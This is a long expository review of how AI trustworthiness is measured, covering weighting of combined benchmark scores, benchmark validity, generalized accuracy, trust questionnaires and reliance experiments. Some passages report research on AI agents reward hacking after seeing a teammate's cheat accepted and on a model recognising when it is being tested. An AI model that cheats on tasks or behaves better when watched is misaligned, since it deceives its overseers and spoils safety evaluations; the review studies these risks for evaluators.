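Suppose model A scores 0.9 for accuracy, 0.3 for robustness and 0.9 for fairness on a benchmark suite, and model B scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. With equal weights, both average 0.70. If a buyer doubles the weight of robustness, B leads by 0.675 to 0.60. If she doubles the weight of accuracy instead, A leads by 0.75 to 0.725. Two buyers can agree on all six scores and still disagree about which model is more trustworthy, because attacks would harm one of them more. The choice of weights is a value judgment, so better tests would not settle it.

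Equal weights are a value judgment too, and their effect depends on how each score is scaled. If the highest robustness achieved so far is 0.6, the suite might report robustness as a fraction of that record. A's robustness would then be 0.5 and B's 1.0, and with equal weights B's combined score would be higher, at 0.83 to A's 0.77.

The table shows the same problem in real scores that Steinle took from DecodingTrust. Higher scores are better. The robustness weighting gives 20 percent to each of the three kinds of robustness and 8 percent to each of the other dimensions. The toxicity weighting gives 30 percent to toxicity and 10 percent to each of the other dimensions.

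| | Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 80.0 | 47.0 | 41.0 |
| Stereotype bias | 97.6 | 87.0 | 77.0 |
| Robustness to adversarial inputs | 51.0 | 56.7 | 64.0 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar data | 75.7 | 73.6 | 87.6 |
| Robustness to adversarial demonstrations | 55.5 | 81.3 | 77.9 |
| Privacy | 97.4 | 70.1 | 66.1 |
| Machine ethics | 40.6 | 86.4 | 76.6 |
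| Fairness | 100.0 | 77.6 | 63.7 |
| **Equal weights** | 74.7 | 72.5 | 69.2 |
| **Robustness weighting** | 69.7 | 71.8 | 71.9 |
| **Toxicity weighting** | 75.8 | 67.4 | 63.6 |

Llama 2 comes first with equal weights and last with the robustness weighting. The way a suite divides trustworthiness into dimensions also acts as a weighting. Because DecodingTrust has three dimensions for robustness, robustness makes up three eighths of an equally weighted average. If the suite merged those three into one, leaving six dimensions, Llama 2's lead over GPT-4 would grow from 5.5 to 12.6 points.

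Llama 2's perfect fairness score is less impressive because three models with much lower average scores also scored 100. A model that gives everyone the same answer treats all groups equally even if the answer is useless, which may partly explain these scores.

Developers can't easily improve every dimension of trustworthiness at once, so they can't easily avoid choosing how to weight them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes recent studies in which training meant to improve one dimension, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse.

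### Sampled preferences and profiles

Steinle proposes a method called preference sampling, which uses many sets of weights instead of one, and compares it to a hiring panel whose members each recommend a candidate. A program draws thousands of sets of weights at random and finds the model with the highest weighted sum for each set. A model's score is the share of draws in which it ranks first. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions that add up to one. A user who cares most about privacy can shift the distribution toward privacy, slightly or strongly depending on how sure she is. Steinle simulated the panel, so the results don't show what real people prefer.

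When Steinle favored no dimension, GPT-4 won 44.9 percent of the draws on TrustLLM's data, and five of the 21 models shared practically all the wins. The method rewards models that are especially strong on particular dimensions. Ernie, which comes second when Steinle averages the scores, won practically no draws. A model from Open Assistant, which comes 17th, won 9.8 percent, apparently because it has the highest fairness score. A buyer who wants an all-round model would be unlikely to choose the Open Assistant model over Ernie, and Steinle acknowledges that the method may penalize models that often finish second. The result also depends on which models take part, because two nearly identical versions of a model would split the draws that one could have won alone.

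A weighted sum lets a high score in one dimension make up for a very low score in another. Suppose one model scores 1 and 0 on two dimensions, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.4 on both. With any weights that add up to 1, one of the first two gets at least 0.5 and the third gets 0.4, so the third never wins, although the other two each fail completely on one dimension. For 11 models in TrustLLM's data, no other model scored higher on every dimension, yet six of the 11 never won even when Steinle tried up to 100 million sets of weights. Steinle concludes that these six should not count as trustworthy, but accepts that some requirements are absolute. For example, an intrusion alarm that arrives too late is useless, however accurate it is. A buyer with a minimum requirement for each dimension could reasonably disagree with Steinle about the six models.

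In *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin of the firm Evolutionairy AI propose giving buyers a profile of a model rather than a ranking. The profile would report separately on properties such as calibration, resistance to suggestion and stability across contexts, for a stated version of the model and a stated field of use. Where a ranking shows only that model A beat model B, a profile could also show that A is more accurate but more likely to agree with a user who is confidently wrong, which a law firm would want to know.

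Scale AI takes a small step in this direction with *Fortress*, a benchmark that pairs each harmful request with a similar harmless one and reports separate scores for risk and unnecessary refusals. Artificial Analysis uses a version of the same benchmark in its combined index. Combining scores can hide how much a ranking depends on their weights. Suppose one model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests and answers 70 percent of harmless ones, while another refuses 90 percent and answers 95 percent. The second leads by 92.5 to 84.5 with equal weights, but the first leads by 91.75 to 91.25 if refusing harmful requests counts three times as much as answering harmless ones. Although Scale AI keeps its two scores separate, it still has to rank the models, and it does so by risk alone.

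Ghosh and colleagues defend a single grade because people without technical training have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a system. If testers publish a profile instead, the buyer has to weigh the dimensions herself. She knows her own risks better than the testers do but probably understands the tests less well. A compromise is to publish a summary together with everything that went into it. NIST (2025) has tried this with "measurement trees", which combine unlike results in a transparent summary that users can customize.

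### Whether a benchmark measures what its name says

Changing the weights in a combined score doesn't help if the "fairness" score doesn't measure fairness. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark papers address this problem of validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. From these, 29 experts selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. The experts recorded how each paper defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

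About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as often happens with terms such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53 percent presented evidence that the benchmark was valid. Many benchmarks also used data that was easy to get. For instance, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so scores on a benchmark that borrows its questions won't predict how a model handles larger numbers.

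Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark designers should define the property they want to measure, avoid measuring unrelated skills along with it (such as following a strict answer format), choose a representative sample of tasks, and state the limits of any reused data. They should also check whether models have seen the questions in training, report statistical uncertainty, study models' errors, and explain why the score supports their claims.

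The counts are approximate. When reviewers assessed 46 of the papers twice, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Only about 8 percent of the benchmarks it covers concerned alignment, so it is better evidence about tests of ability than about tests of trustworthiness.

A benchmark can follow much of this advice and still contain bad questions, so following it evidently can't replace checking the questions. Bean and colleagues examined GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and judged it generally valid for that subject, although models have probably seen some of its questions. But Stanford HAI cites a review that found 42 percent of GSM8K's questions invalid, compared with 2 percent for another mathematics benchmark.

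Another way to examine validity is to look for patterns across many benchmarks. Psychologists infer traits such as extraversion from questionnaire answers that tend to go together, and researchers can treat models' scores in the same way. In the simplest latent factor model,

s = λθ + ε,

where s is a model's score on a benchmark, θ is the model's hidden ability, λ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and ε is error. If several mathematics benchmarks rank models similarly, the method attributes the shared part of the scores to a common ability and the rest to quirks of each benchmark.

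Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows that the main hidden factor behind benchmark scores can mostly reflect model size, because larger models do better on most benchmarks. Similarly, children with bigger feet read better because they are older. Someone who found a common factor behind scores for truthfulness, robustness and privacy might call it "trustworthiness" when it only reflected the number of parameters.

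Kearns instead assumes that a model's size influences its abilities, and that these abilities, plus error, determine its scores. On results from a public leaderboard, this approach removed the dominant size factor and fit the data better than the usual factor model, after adjusting for complexity. It also predicted scores on new kinds of benchmark more accurately than a method based on how performance grows with size.

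Kearns argues that many flawed benchmarks together can give a good estimate of an ability because their errors average out, but this works only if the errors are independent. If a model has seen the questions from all the benchmarks in training, every score will be too high, and so will the average. Kearns applied the method to abilities such as reasoning, so it hasn't produced a measure of trustworthiness. But it suggests a way to check whether benchmarks belong in the same category. Once researchers have allowed for model size, two robustness benchmarks should agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a fairness benchmark. If they don't, there is little reason to group them under one heading in a suite.

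### These questions and others like them

Even a valid benchmark contains only some of the questions its designers could have asked. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all the similar questions they represent.

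Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and a model always answers the same 180 correctly. The model's accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 90 percent, and running the test again would give the same score. But if the 200 questions are a random sample from a larger set, the model's accuracy on that set could plausibly be from about 86 to 94 percent.

Suppose a second model always gets 186 right. It correctly answers 16 questions that the first model gets wrong, and misses 10 that the first gets right. It is certainly 3 percentage points better on this benchmark. On the larger set, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 2 points worse to 8 points better, so the second model may not be better there. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, warns that real pairs of models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A seller who advertises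 a difference in benchmark accuracy as a difference in generalized accuracy is overstating the evidence.

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but not among AI evaluators. In a simple version, the chance p of a right answer depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty.

A model with an ability of 2 has an 88 percent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and a 50 percent chance at difficulty 2. The statistician assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve and estimates the abilities and difficulties from the models' answers. With 22 language models and three benchmarks, this method usually gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. It requires more assumptions, some of which the data can help to check.

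The method also separates inconsistency between answers to the same question from differences in accuracy between questions. The models in one set of tests averaged about 83 percent both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, they answered repeated questions more consistently, but their accuracy varied more between questions. A user could probably improve the logic answers by asking several times and taking the most common one. With a hard table problem, the user would more often get the same mistake again.

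*AI Cartography* (2026) applies a similar analysis to whole leaderboards. It divides the variation in scores among the models' architecture, the benchmark, the people who submitted the results, and choices made in tuning and deployment. If much of the variation came from the submitters, a high rank might show only that a submitter was good at preparing models for the test.

### From the test to actual use

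Generalized accuracy still describes performance only on questions like those in the benchmark. Princeton University researchers reported on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models in their comments on NIST's draft guidance for benchmark evaluations. They called their findings preliminary but consistent with a growing number of reports of a gap between agents' benchmark results and their performance in real use.

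Some of the gap comes from who uses the model. AILuminate simulates users with little or moderate technical knowledge who send a single message. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted an attack to a particular model would get many more unsafe replies. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models had Good or Very Good grades in normal use, but safety got worse for every model when testers used jailbreaks.

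Developers also adapt their models to popular tests. They may do this without intending to cheat, because they keep the techniques that raise scores. MLCommons forbids some obvious tricks, such as training a chatbot to refuse all questions about the benchmark's topics, and requires developers to label a system as untested if they have changed its instructions since the test. Private questions also help. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST now runs tests on data that developers can't see.

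Private questions don't help if a model can recognize a test, because a question that no model has seen may still look artificial. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), its published report on that language model's tests and limits, describes more signs that the model recognized when it was being tested. Such signs don't prove that a model behaves better in tests than elsewhere, but the possible effect is large. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 5 percent of harmful requests, but none when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 60 percent of test prompts, testers will measure a rate of 2 percent. If the next version recognizes 90 percent, they will measure 0.5 percent and report a fourfold improvement, although users will still get unsafe replies to 5 percent of harmful requests.

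Agents may also behave differently in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that rarely cheated on tasks when they worked alone. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent of them cheated. These agents would have scored well for honesty on a benchmark that tests one agent at a time. A company that plans to use agents in teams should test them in teams, including some with a member that cheats.

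Evaluators know about most of these problems, and Ghosh and colleagues state that no evaluation can guarantee safety. They argue that testing is still necessary because nobody can yet determine how a language model will behave by inspecting its internal workings. NIST calls benchmarks "one important tool", and even Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, who criticize what they call benchmark culture, want to supplement benchmarks, not replace them. Without standard tests, buyers would have to rely on evidence chosen by the seller, as they mostly did before suites such as HELM Safety.

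The evaluators are right that test results are among the best evidence available, but bad results are usually more informative than good ones. The bank can reject a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in reply to simple messages from amateurs, since there is little reason to expect it to do better against experts. If the chatbot is rated Very Good, the bank still has to find out how it handles long conversations, the bank's own instructions and customers who try to trick it.

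## Questionnaires that ask people how much they trust a model

The bank has to ask customers whether they trust its chatbot, because good benchmark results don't guarantee that they will. Researchers usually do this with a questionnaire, also called a scale, which is a list of statements, or items, that people rate from, say, 1 to 7. Researchers average the ratings of several items because the rating of a single item would depend too much on its exact wording.

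*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 30 ways of measuring trust in automated systems, from questionnaires to heart rate. The most common was a scale that researchers created for their own study, often with a single question. Among questionnaires with a cited source, the most common was the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale, which was published in a journal in 2000.

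### A scale built from words

Five of the 12 items express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system." The other seven include "The system is reliable" and "I can trust the system." People rate each item from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). To get a single trust score, researchers subtract each distrust rating from 8, so that a 2 for "deceptive" becomes a 6, and then average all 12 numbers.

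In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) describe how they built the scale. They wanted the items to come from data, because earlier questionnaires had come from competing theories of trust. Seven graduate students in linguistics or English first judged which words had to do with trust. Then 120 people at a university rated how closely each of 96 words was related to trust or distrust. Finally, 30 people compared the 30 highest-rated words in pairs for similarity. The researchers grouped the words that people considered similar and wrote a statement for each group. For example, "deception", "lie", "phony" and four other words became "The system is deceptive."

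Nobody in these studies rated an actual machine, and Jian and colleagues called the result a proposed scale. *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review from the HRI Scale Database, notes that participants rated words, but the finished scale consists of statements, and it is unclear whether anyone tested those statements. Researchers used the scale widely for more than 20 years with little further validation.

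### One scale or two

A first check on any questionnaire is internal consistency, meaning whether people who give high ratings on one item also tend to give them on the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. If k items vary equally and the average correlation between them is r,

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With 12 items and an average correlation of 0.57, alpha is 0.94. Researchers generally consider anything above 0.8 good. But a high alpha does not show that the items measure only one thing. If the items form two groups of six, with correlations of 0.7 between items in the same group and only 0.3 between items in different groups, alpha is still 0.92.

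Factor analysis is a better check because it estimates how many hidden quantities the answers reflect. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, used it to test the scale in an experiment whose predictions they had registered in advance. Each of 1,485 people in the United States watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, with one system behaving well and the other badly. In the bad videos, the chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

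The answers did not fit a single factor running from distrust to trust. An index of misfit that should be below 0.06 was 0.157. Using separate factors for the seven trust items and the five distrust items lowered it to 0.103, which is still too high. It also raised a second index, which should be at least 0.95, from 0.887 to 0.952. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a trust score and a distrust score, and strongly advise against combining them.

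Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, because their ratings for the two had a correlation of about −0.95. The correlation was −0.70 in Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, but it measured something different. The −0.95 comes from comparing words, and shows that a word close in meaning to trust, such as "honesty", is far in meaning from distrust. The −0.70 comes from people's ratings of a system, and a person can both trust and distrust the same system.

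A single score hides this. Suppose a driver has just rented a car, knows nothing about its sign-reading camera and rates every item 2. Her overall score is 3.7. Another driver has used the same camera for a year, trusts it in sunshine and distrusts it in sleet. He rates the trust items 5 and the distrust items 6, and his overall score is 3.8. The carmaker could reassure the first driver with evidence, but would have to fix the camera to reassure the second.

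The two factors may partly be an effect of wording, since some people misread or skip over negative statements. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that data on emotions support the distinction. Positive feelings had a correlation of 0.41 with trust and −0.17 with distrust, whereas the second figure would be close to −0.41 if distrust were simply the opposite of trust. But the emotion questionnaire also has positive and negative items, so wording could explain part of that pattern too. A more convincing test would be whether distrust scores help predict what people do with a system's output among people with equal trust scores.

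Other questionnaires divide trust differently. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an 11-item scale based on a theory that divides trust into benevolence, integrity and competence. Two-factor and three-factor models fit almost equally well, and benevolence and integrity had a correlation of 0.97, so the researchers merged them. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) presents a scale with four parts, one of which is perceived risk. The same score therefore means different things on different questionnaires.

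### Whether scores follow the system's behavior

If a questionnaire measures trust in a system, scores should fall when people learn that the system is bad. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the Trust in Automation Scale this way in two studies with 270 people each. Participants read a short story about an AI system and then filled in the scale. In one story, an assistant on a comparison website helped the reader choose a phone plan. In the first study, the researchers varied the assistant's performance, so that the plan it ranked first either suited the reader or had poor reception and too little data. In the second, they varied its integrity, so that it either ranked plans by quality or put sponsors' plans first without saying so. The table shows the average scores.

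| What varied | System | Bad version | Good version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Self-driving car | 2.95 | 4.55 |
| Performance | Phone plan assistant | 3.38 | 5.03 |
| Performance | Medical diagnosis app | 2.66 | 4.66 |
| Integrity | Self-driving car | 3.03 | 4.78 |
| Integrity | Phone plan assistant | 2.83 | 5.09 |
| Integrity | Flight booking app | 3.18 | 4.83 |

The differences are very large, between 1.5 and 2.5 standard deviations. Scharowski and colleagues' videos had a similar effect, with an average trust score of 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one.

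McGrath and colleagues also checked whether the scores agreed with related measures, with mixed results. They expected people who generally trust machines to trust these systems more. In the first study this held reliably only for the good versions, where the correlations were between 0.41 and 0.67. For the bad versions they were between −0.09 and 0.15, perhaps because a bad experience outweighs a person's general attitude. People's general trust in others was mostly unrelated to the scores. This may not be a flaw in the scale, since McGrath and colleagues knew of no evidence that trust in people carries over to AI.

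Trust scores predicted whether people said they would use the system. For the self-driving car in the first study, a statistical model explained 35 percent of the variation in intentions without the trust score and 77 percent with it. But participants rated "I can trust the system" right before "I would follow the system's recommendation", so some of the agreement probably comes from the similarity of the questions. McGrath and colleagues accept that intentions are a limited substitute for behavior.

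Twelve items take too long to answer repeatedly while working with a system, so McGrath and colleagues made a short form from three of the strongest items, on whether the person is confident in the system, finds it reliable and can trust it. The weakest item was "I am familiar with the system", which makes sense because people can be very familiar with a system they distrust. In two further studies with 182 and 180 people, half the participants used the full scale and half the short form. The short form separated good and bad assistants at least as well as the full scale, by 2.1 standard deviations for performance and 1.9 for integrity, compared with 1.6 and 1.8.

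None of the short form's three items mentions integrity, so it can show that trust has fallen after a hidden sponsorship but not why. The two forms are also not interchangeable. The badly performing phone plan assistant averaged 3.45 on the full scale and 2.66 on the short form, probably because many people who thought it was incompetent did not think it was deceptive. A researcher who switched forms halfway through a project could mistake this difference for a loss of trust.

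Even within one questionnaire, the midpoint of the scale may not be neutral. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the original scale is skewed toward positive ratings. This skew matters more for deciding whether an average of 4.5 is high than for comparing two versions of a system.

### What two decades of studies left out

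Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, collected 1,156 articles published from 2000 to 2023 that measured people's trust in AI. They then closely read 128 of the most cited, choosing some from each discipline. In 56 of these (44 percent), the researchers measured trust without a theoretical model of it. Only six articles had explicit hypotheses that came from a theory of trust.

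The most cited article introduced a popular method for explaining models' predictions. It reported people's answers to questions such as whether they would trust a given prediction, but never defined trust. Benk and colleagues ask whether "trust" has become just a convenient word.

Of the 128 articles, 84 percent reported a single study, and 69 percent measured trust only once. A single measurement cannot show how a driver's trust changes after the camera's first mistake, or whether it recovers. Standardized questionnaires were used in 74 articles, but they came from 51 different sources. The most common, the Trust in Automation Scale, appeared in only 17 articles. Even two studies that use it may not be comparable, because separate scores for trust and distrust are recommended for the German translation, while the English original combines them.

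People outside rich Western countries are also largely missing from this research. About 80 percent of the 1,156 articles came from the Global North, and more than half from the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. Benk and colleagues call for theories suited to particular kinds of AI, projects that combine several studies, and using the same measurement tools across cultures. Highly cited articles tend to be older, so the close reading may understate recent improvements. The two validations described above are signs of progress, but both recruited only people in the United States.

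### What a national percentage means

Population surveys cover many more countries. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) gives fuller results from the 47-country survey in which 46 percent of people were willing to trust AI. The researchers recruited participants from representative online panels between November 2024 and January 2025. In advanced economies, 39 percent trusted AI systems, compared with 57 percent in emerging economies. Crowdfund Insider's *Australia Lags in Trust of AI Despite Growing Use* gives a figure of 36 percent for Australia.

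The figures depend heavily on wording. In the same survey, 72 percent accepted the use of AI, which means many people accept it but are not willing to trust it. Gillespie and colleagues call the 54 percent who were not willing to trust AI "wary", a term that seems to include people who were unsure. The University of Melbourne's press release, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, calls them "unwilling", which is a stronger claim.

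These percentages are weak evidence of how much people trust any particular model. The headline figure comes from a question about "AI systems", and respondents may imagine very different ones. Suppose 70 percent of a country would trust a navigation app and 20 percent would trust software that screens job applicants. If half the respondents think of each, 45 percent will say they trust AI. If news about navigation apps leads 70 percent of respondents to think of those, the figure will rise to 55 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind about either system.

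This also makes trends hard to interpret. Melbourne Business School's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) compares its results for 17 countries with those from a survey in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The two surveys had different respondents, so the researchers could not track changes in individuals. What people understand by "AI" has probably also changed since 2022.

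The gap of 18 percentage points between emerging and advanced economies is another reason for caution. People in both groups of countries use many of the same chatbots. These may work better in some languages than in others, but they are probably not more trustworthy in the countries where more people trust them. The gap more likely reflects people's circumstances, their hopes for the technology and how they answer surveys. A bank that wants to know whether customers trust its chatbot should ask them about that chatbot.

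### Whether the trust is deserved

A questionnaire can measure trust well and still not show whether the trust is deserved. McGrath and colleagues' participants never used the phone plan assistant, but their trust in it rose when they read that it had been honest. If an advertiser had falsely told them that a dishonest assistant had been honest, their trust would presumably have risen just as much, and the scale would have measured the increase correctly.

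Asking better-informed people does not solve the problem. Gillespie and colleagues found that people with AI training report more trust. But *Beyond AI Literacy* describes a test of 800 adults in Israel in which people who knew more about AI's role in society, and about how to judge knowledge claims, trusted generative AI less. Both results may well be right, since training and tested knowledge differ. Neither shows which group's level of trust is closer to what is warranted.

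To find out whether people's trust in a model is justified, researchers would have to compare trust scores with evidence about the model itself. For example, they could give the same questionnaire to users of several sign-reading cameras with known error rates, and repeat it over months of driving. If drivers trusted the more accurate cameras more, their trust would at least depend on accuracy, as it should. But the comparison would not show whether a camera that is right 97 percent of the time deserves a trust score of 5 or 6, because that also depends on how much harm a misread sign can do.

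## Experiments on whether people rely on a model when they should

The carmaker can also observe whether drivers accept the camera's correct readings and reject its wrong ones, regardless of their questionnaire answers. Researchers study this behavior by giving people a series of problems, showing them a model's advice and recording which advice they accept.

### Answering before and after the advice

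If participants see the advice together with the problem, it is hard to tell from their answers whether they relied on it. A driver who gives the same speed limit as the camera may have followed it or read the sign herself. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have participants answer alone first, then see the model's advice and revise their answer if they wish.

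Two measures use only the problems on which either the person or the model was right at first, but not both. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the model's answer when the person was wrong and the model was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps their own answer when they were right and the model was wrong.

Suppose a driver reads the speed limit in 100 blurry photographs, and after each reading she sees a classifier's answer and can change her own. In 40 photographs she is wrong at first and the classifier is right. She switches to its answer in 30 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 0.75. In another 20 she is right at first and the classifier is wrong. She keeps her answer in 8 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 0.40. She under-relied on the classifier in 10 cases and over-relied on it in 12.

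If she and the classifier were both right about 30 of the other photographs and both wrong about 10, her accuracy rises from 50 percent before the advice to 68 percent after it. The classifier alone gets 70 percent, so she would have done slightly better by copying it every time. She kept 8 right answers when the classifier was wrong, but she also rejected 10 of its corrections. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person with advice beats both the person alone and the model alone, so her reliance doesn't qualify, even though the advice helped her a great deal.

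Researchers also calculate over-reliance in different ways, which can give very different rates for the same behavior. In 20 cases the driver was first right and the classifier was wrong, and she accepted its advice in 12 of them, or 60 percent. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides those 12 by all 60 cases in which only one of the two was right, which gives 20 percent. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answer questions with help from AI, divides by all the questions people first got right, which for the driver is 12 out of 50, or 24 percent. The study reports an over-reliance rate of only 1.7 percent, which is not comparable with a rate calculated by Schemmer and colleagues' method.

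### A coefficient for trust

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, proposed a single number instead. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one set of answers reveals about another. Their trust coefficient is

T = I(person, model) / I(person, truth),

where I(person, model) is the mutual information between people's answers and the model's predictions, and I(person, truth) is the mutual information between people's answers and the correct ones. The original formula divides both by the average answering time, which cancels out. A value above one means that people's answers follow the model more closely than they follow the truth, which Schmidt and Biessmann interpret as too much trust.

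In one experiment, crowd workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Some saw plain text, and others saw three words highlighted by one of two methods for explaining the model's predictions. The trust coefficient was 0.713 for plain text, 0.961 with one method and 1.215 with the other. The workers' accuracy rose in the same order, from 78.0 to 81.7 to 84.5 percent, so the group that supposedly trusted the model too much made the fewest mistakes.

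None of these workers saw the model's predictions, and those who read plain text had no contact with the model. A coefficient of 0.713 can hardly describe their trust in it. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) objects more generally that the coefficient measures agreement, not reliance. It suggests showing people each task without the model's answer and letting them choose whether to do it themselves or leave it to the model.

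A value of one is also a poor target. Suppose a task has two equally common categories, errors are spread evenly between them, and the model is right in 80 of 100 cases. Someone who accepts 70 of the 80 correct predictions and 10 of the 20 wrong ones agrees with the model 80 times and is right 80 times. Her coefficient is exactly one, which is supposed to mean perfectly calibrated trust, yet she accepted half of the model's errors. Someone who accepts all the correct predictions and rejects all the wrong ones gets about 0.28, which would suggest she is much too skeptical. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) still lists the coefficient as a way to measure trust in medical AI.

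### Twenty-two studies and no agreed measure

Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. They narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies, 20 of which tested novices. In ten studies, researchers checked only whether the person's final answer followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice, which the review calls the traditional view. In another ten, they also considered the person's first answer, following the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues. In the remaining two, they took the dominance view and assessed whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

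The table shows how the three views classify the same events.

| Person at first | Model | Person finally | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
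| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |

A driver who accepts a correction from the camera shows "correct AI reliance" in one study and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. The last row matters more for the results. If the driver and the camera both misread a sign as 60, her mistake counts as over-reliance in the traditional view, even though she would have made it without the camera.

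Thirteen of the studies reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance. A display that scared people into ignoring the model would look like a success in a study that measured over-reliance alone.

Raees and Papangelis found that interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Their examples of negative influences include difficult tasks and people's misjudgment of their own competence, which designers do not add on purpose, so the result does not mean that five kinds of display did harm. Their examples of interventions with no effect include two common kinds of explanation and showing the AI's uncertainty, which developers add in the hope of helping users.

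### Stated accuracy, confidence and hedges

Telling users how accurate a model is helps them decide whether to use it at all, but not which of its answers to doubt. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if people can't detect a pattern in a model's errors, they do best to accept all its advice when it is more accurate than they are and none when it is less accurate. Telling users only the model's accuracy encourages this policy. A driver who learned that the camera was more accurate than she was on blurry photographs would accept every reading, so her relative AI reliance would rise to 1 and her relative self-reliance would fall to 0.

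A correct accuracy figure can also mislead people. Schemmer and colleagues ran an experiment with a model that was 86 percent accurate at judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. To get enough errors to study, they chose 16 reviews so that the model's advice was wrong on half of them. They did not tell participants the model's accuracy, but someone who had heard "86 percent" and followed all the advice would have got 8 reviews right, as many as they could expect to get by guessing.

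Numerical confidence could be more useful because it differs from case to case. Suppose a model is right 75 percent of the time and a person 70 percent. The model gives 95 percent confidence for half its answers and 55 percent for the rest, and is right at those rates. If the person is equally good at both halves, she can accept the high-confidence answers, use her own judgment for the others, and be right 82.5 percent of the time, more often than either alone. If the model gives 95 percent for everything, she has no reason to reject any of its answers and is right 75 percent of the time.

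Experiments have not settled whether showing people a model's confidence helps them rely on it when they should. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites evidence that a simple confidence indicator may help people adjust their reliance, but Raees and Papangelis list showing uncertainty among the interventions that had no effect. In one experiment that Schemmer and colleagues summarize, ordinary explanations made reliance less appropriate, but explanations that changed with the model's confidence made it more appropriate. Even a well-designed display can fail if the model is poorly calibrated, as many language models are.

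A language model can express uncertainty in words, for example by starting an answer with "I'm not sure, but". *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which these phrases changed how much people relied on a system. Such a change is an improvement only if the phrases appear mostly on wrong answers.

Suppose a model gives 80 right and 20 wrong answers and hedges on 30 of them. If 15 of the hedged answers are wrong, a user who rejects all hedged answers avoids 15 of the 20 errors and loses 15 of the 80 right answers. If the model hedges at random, the same user avoids about 6 errors and loses about 24 right answers. An experiment that measured only the reduction in over-reliance would count the random hedges as helpful too.

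### Explanations

Explanations have received the most attention. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge 16 hotel reviews each, and analyzed the results of 199. All participants saw the model's advice after their first answer, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the model.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
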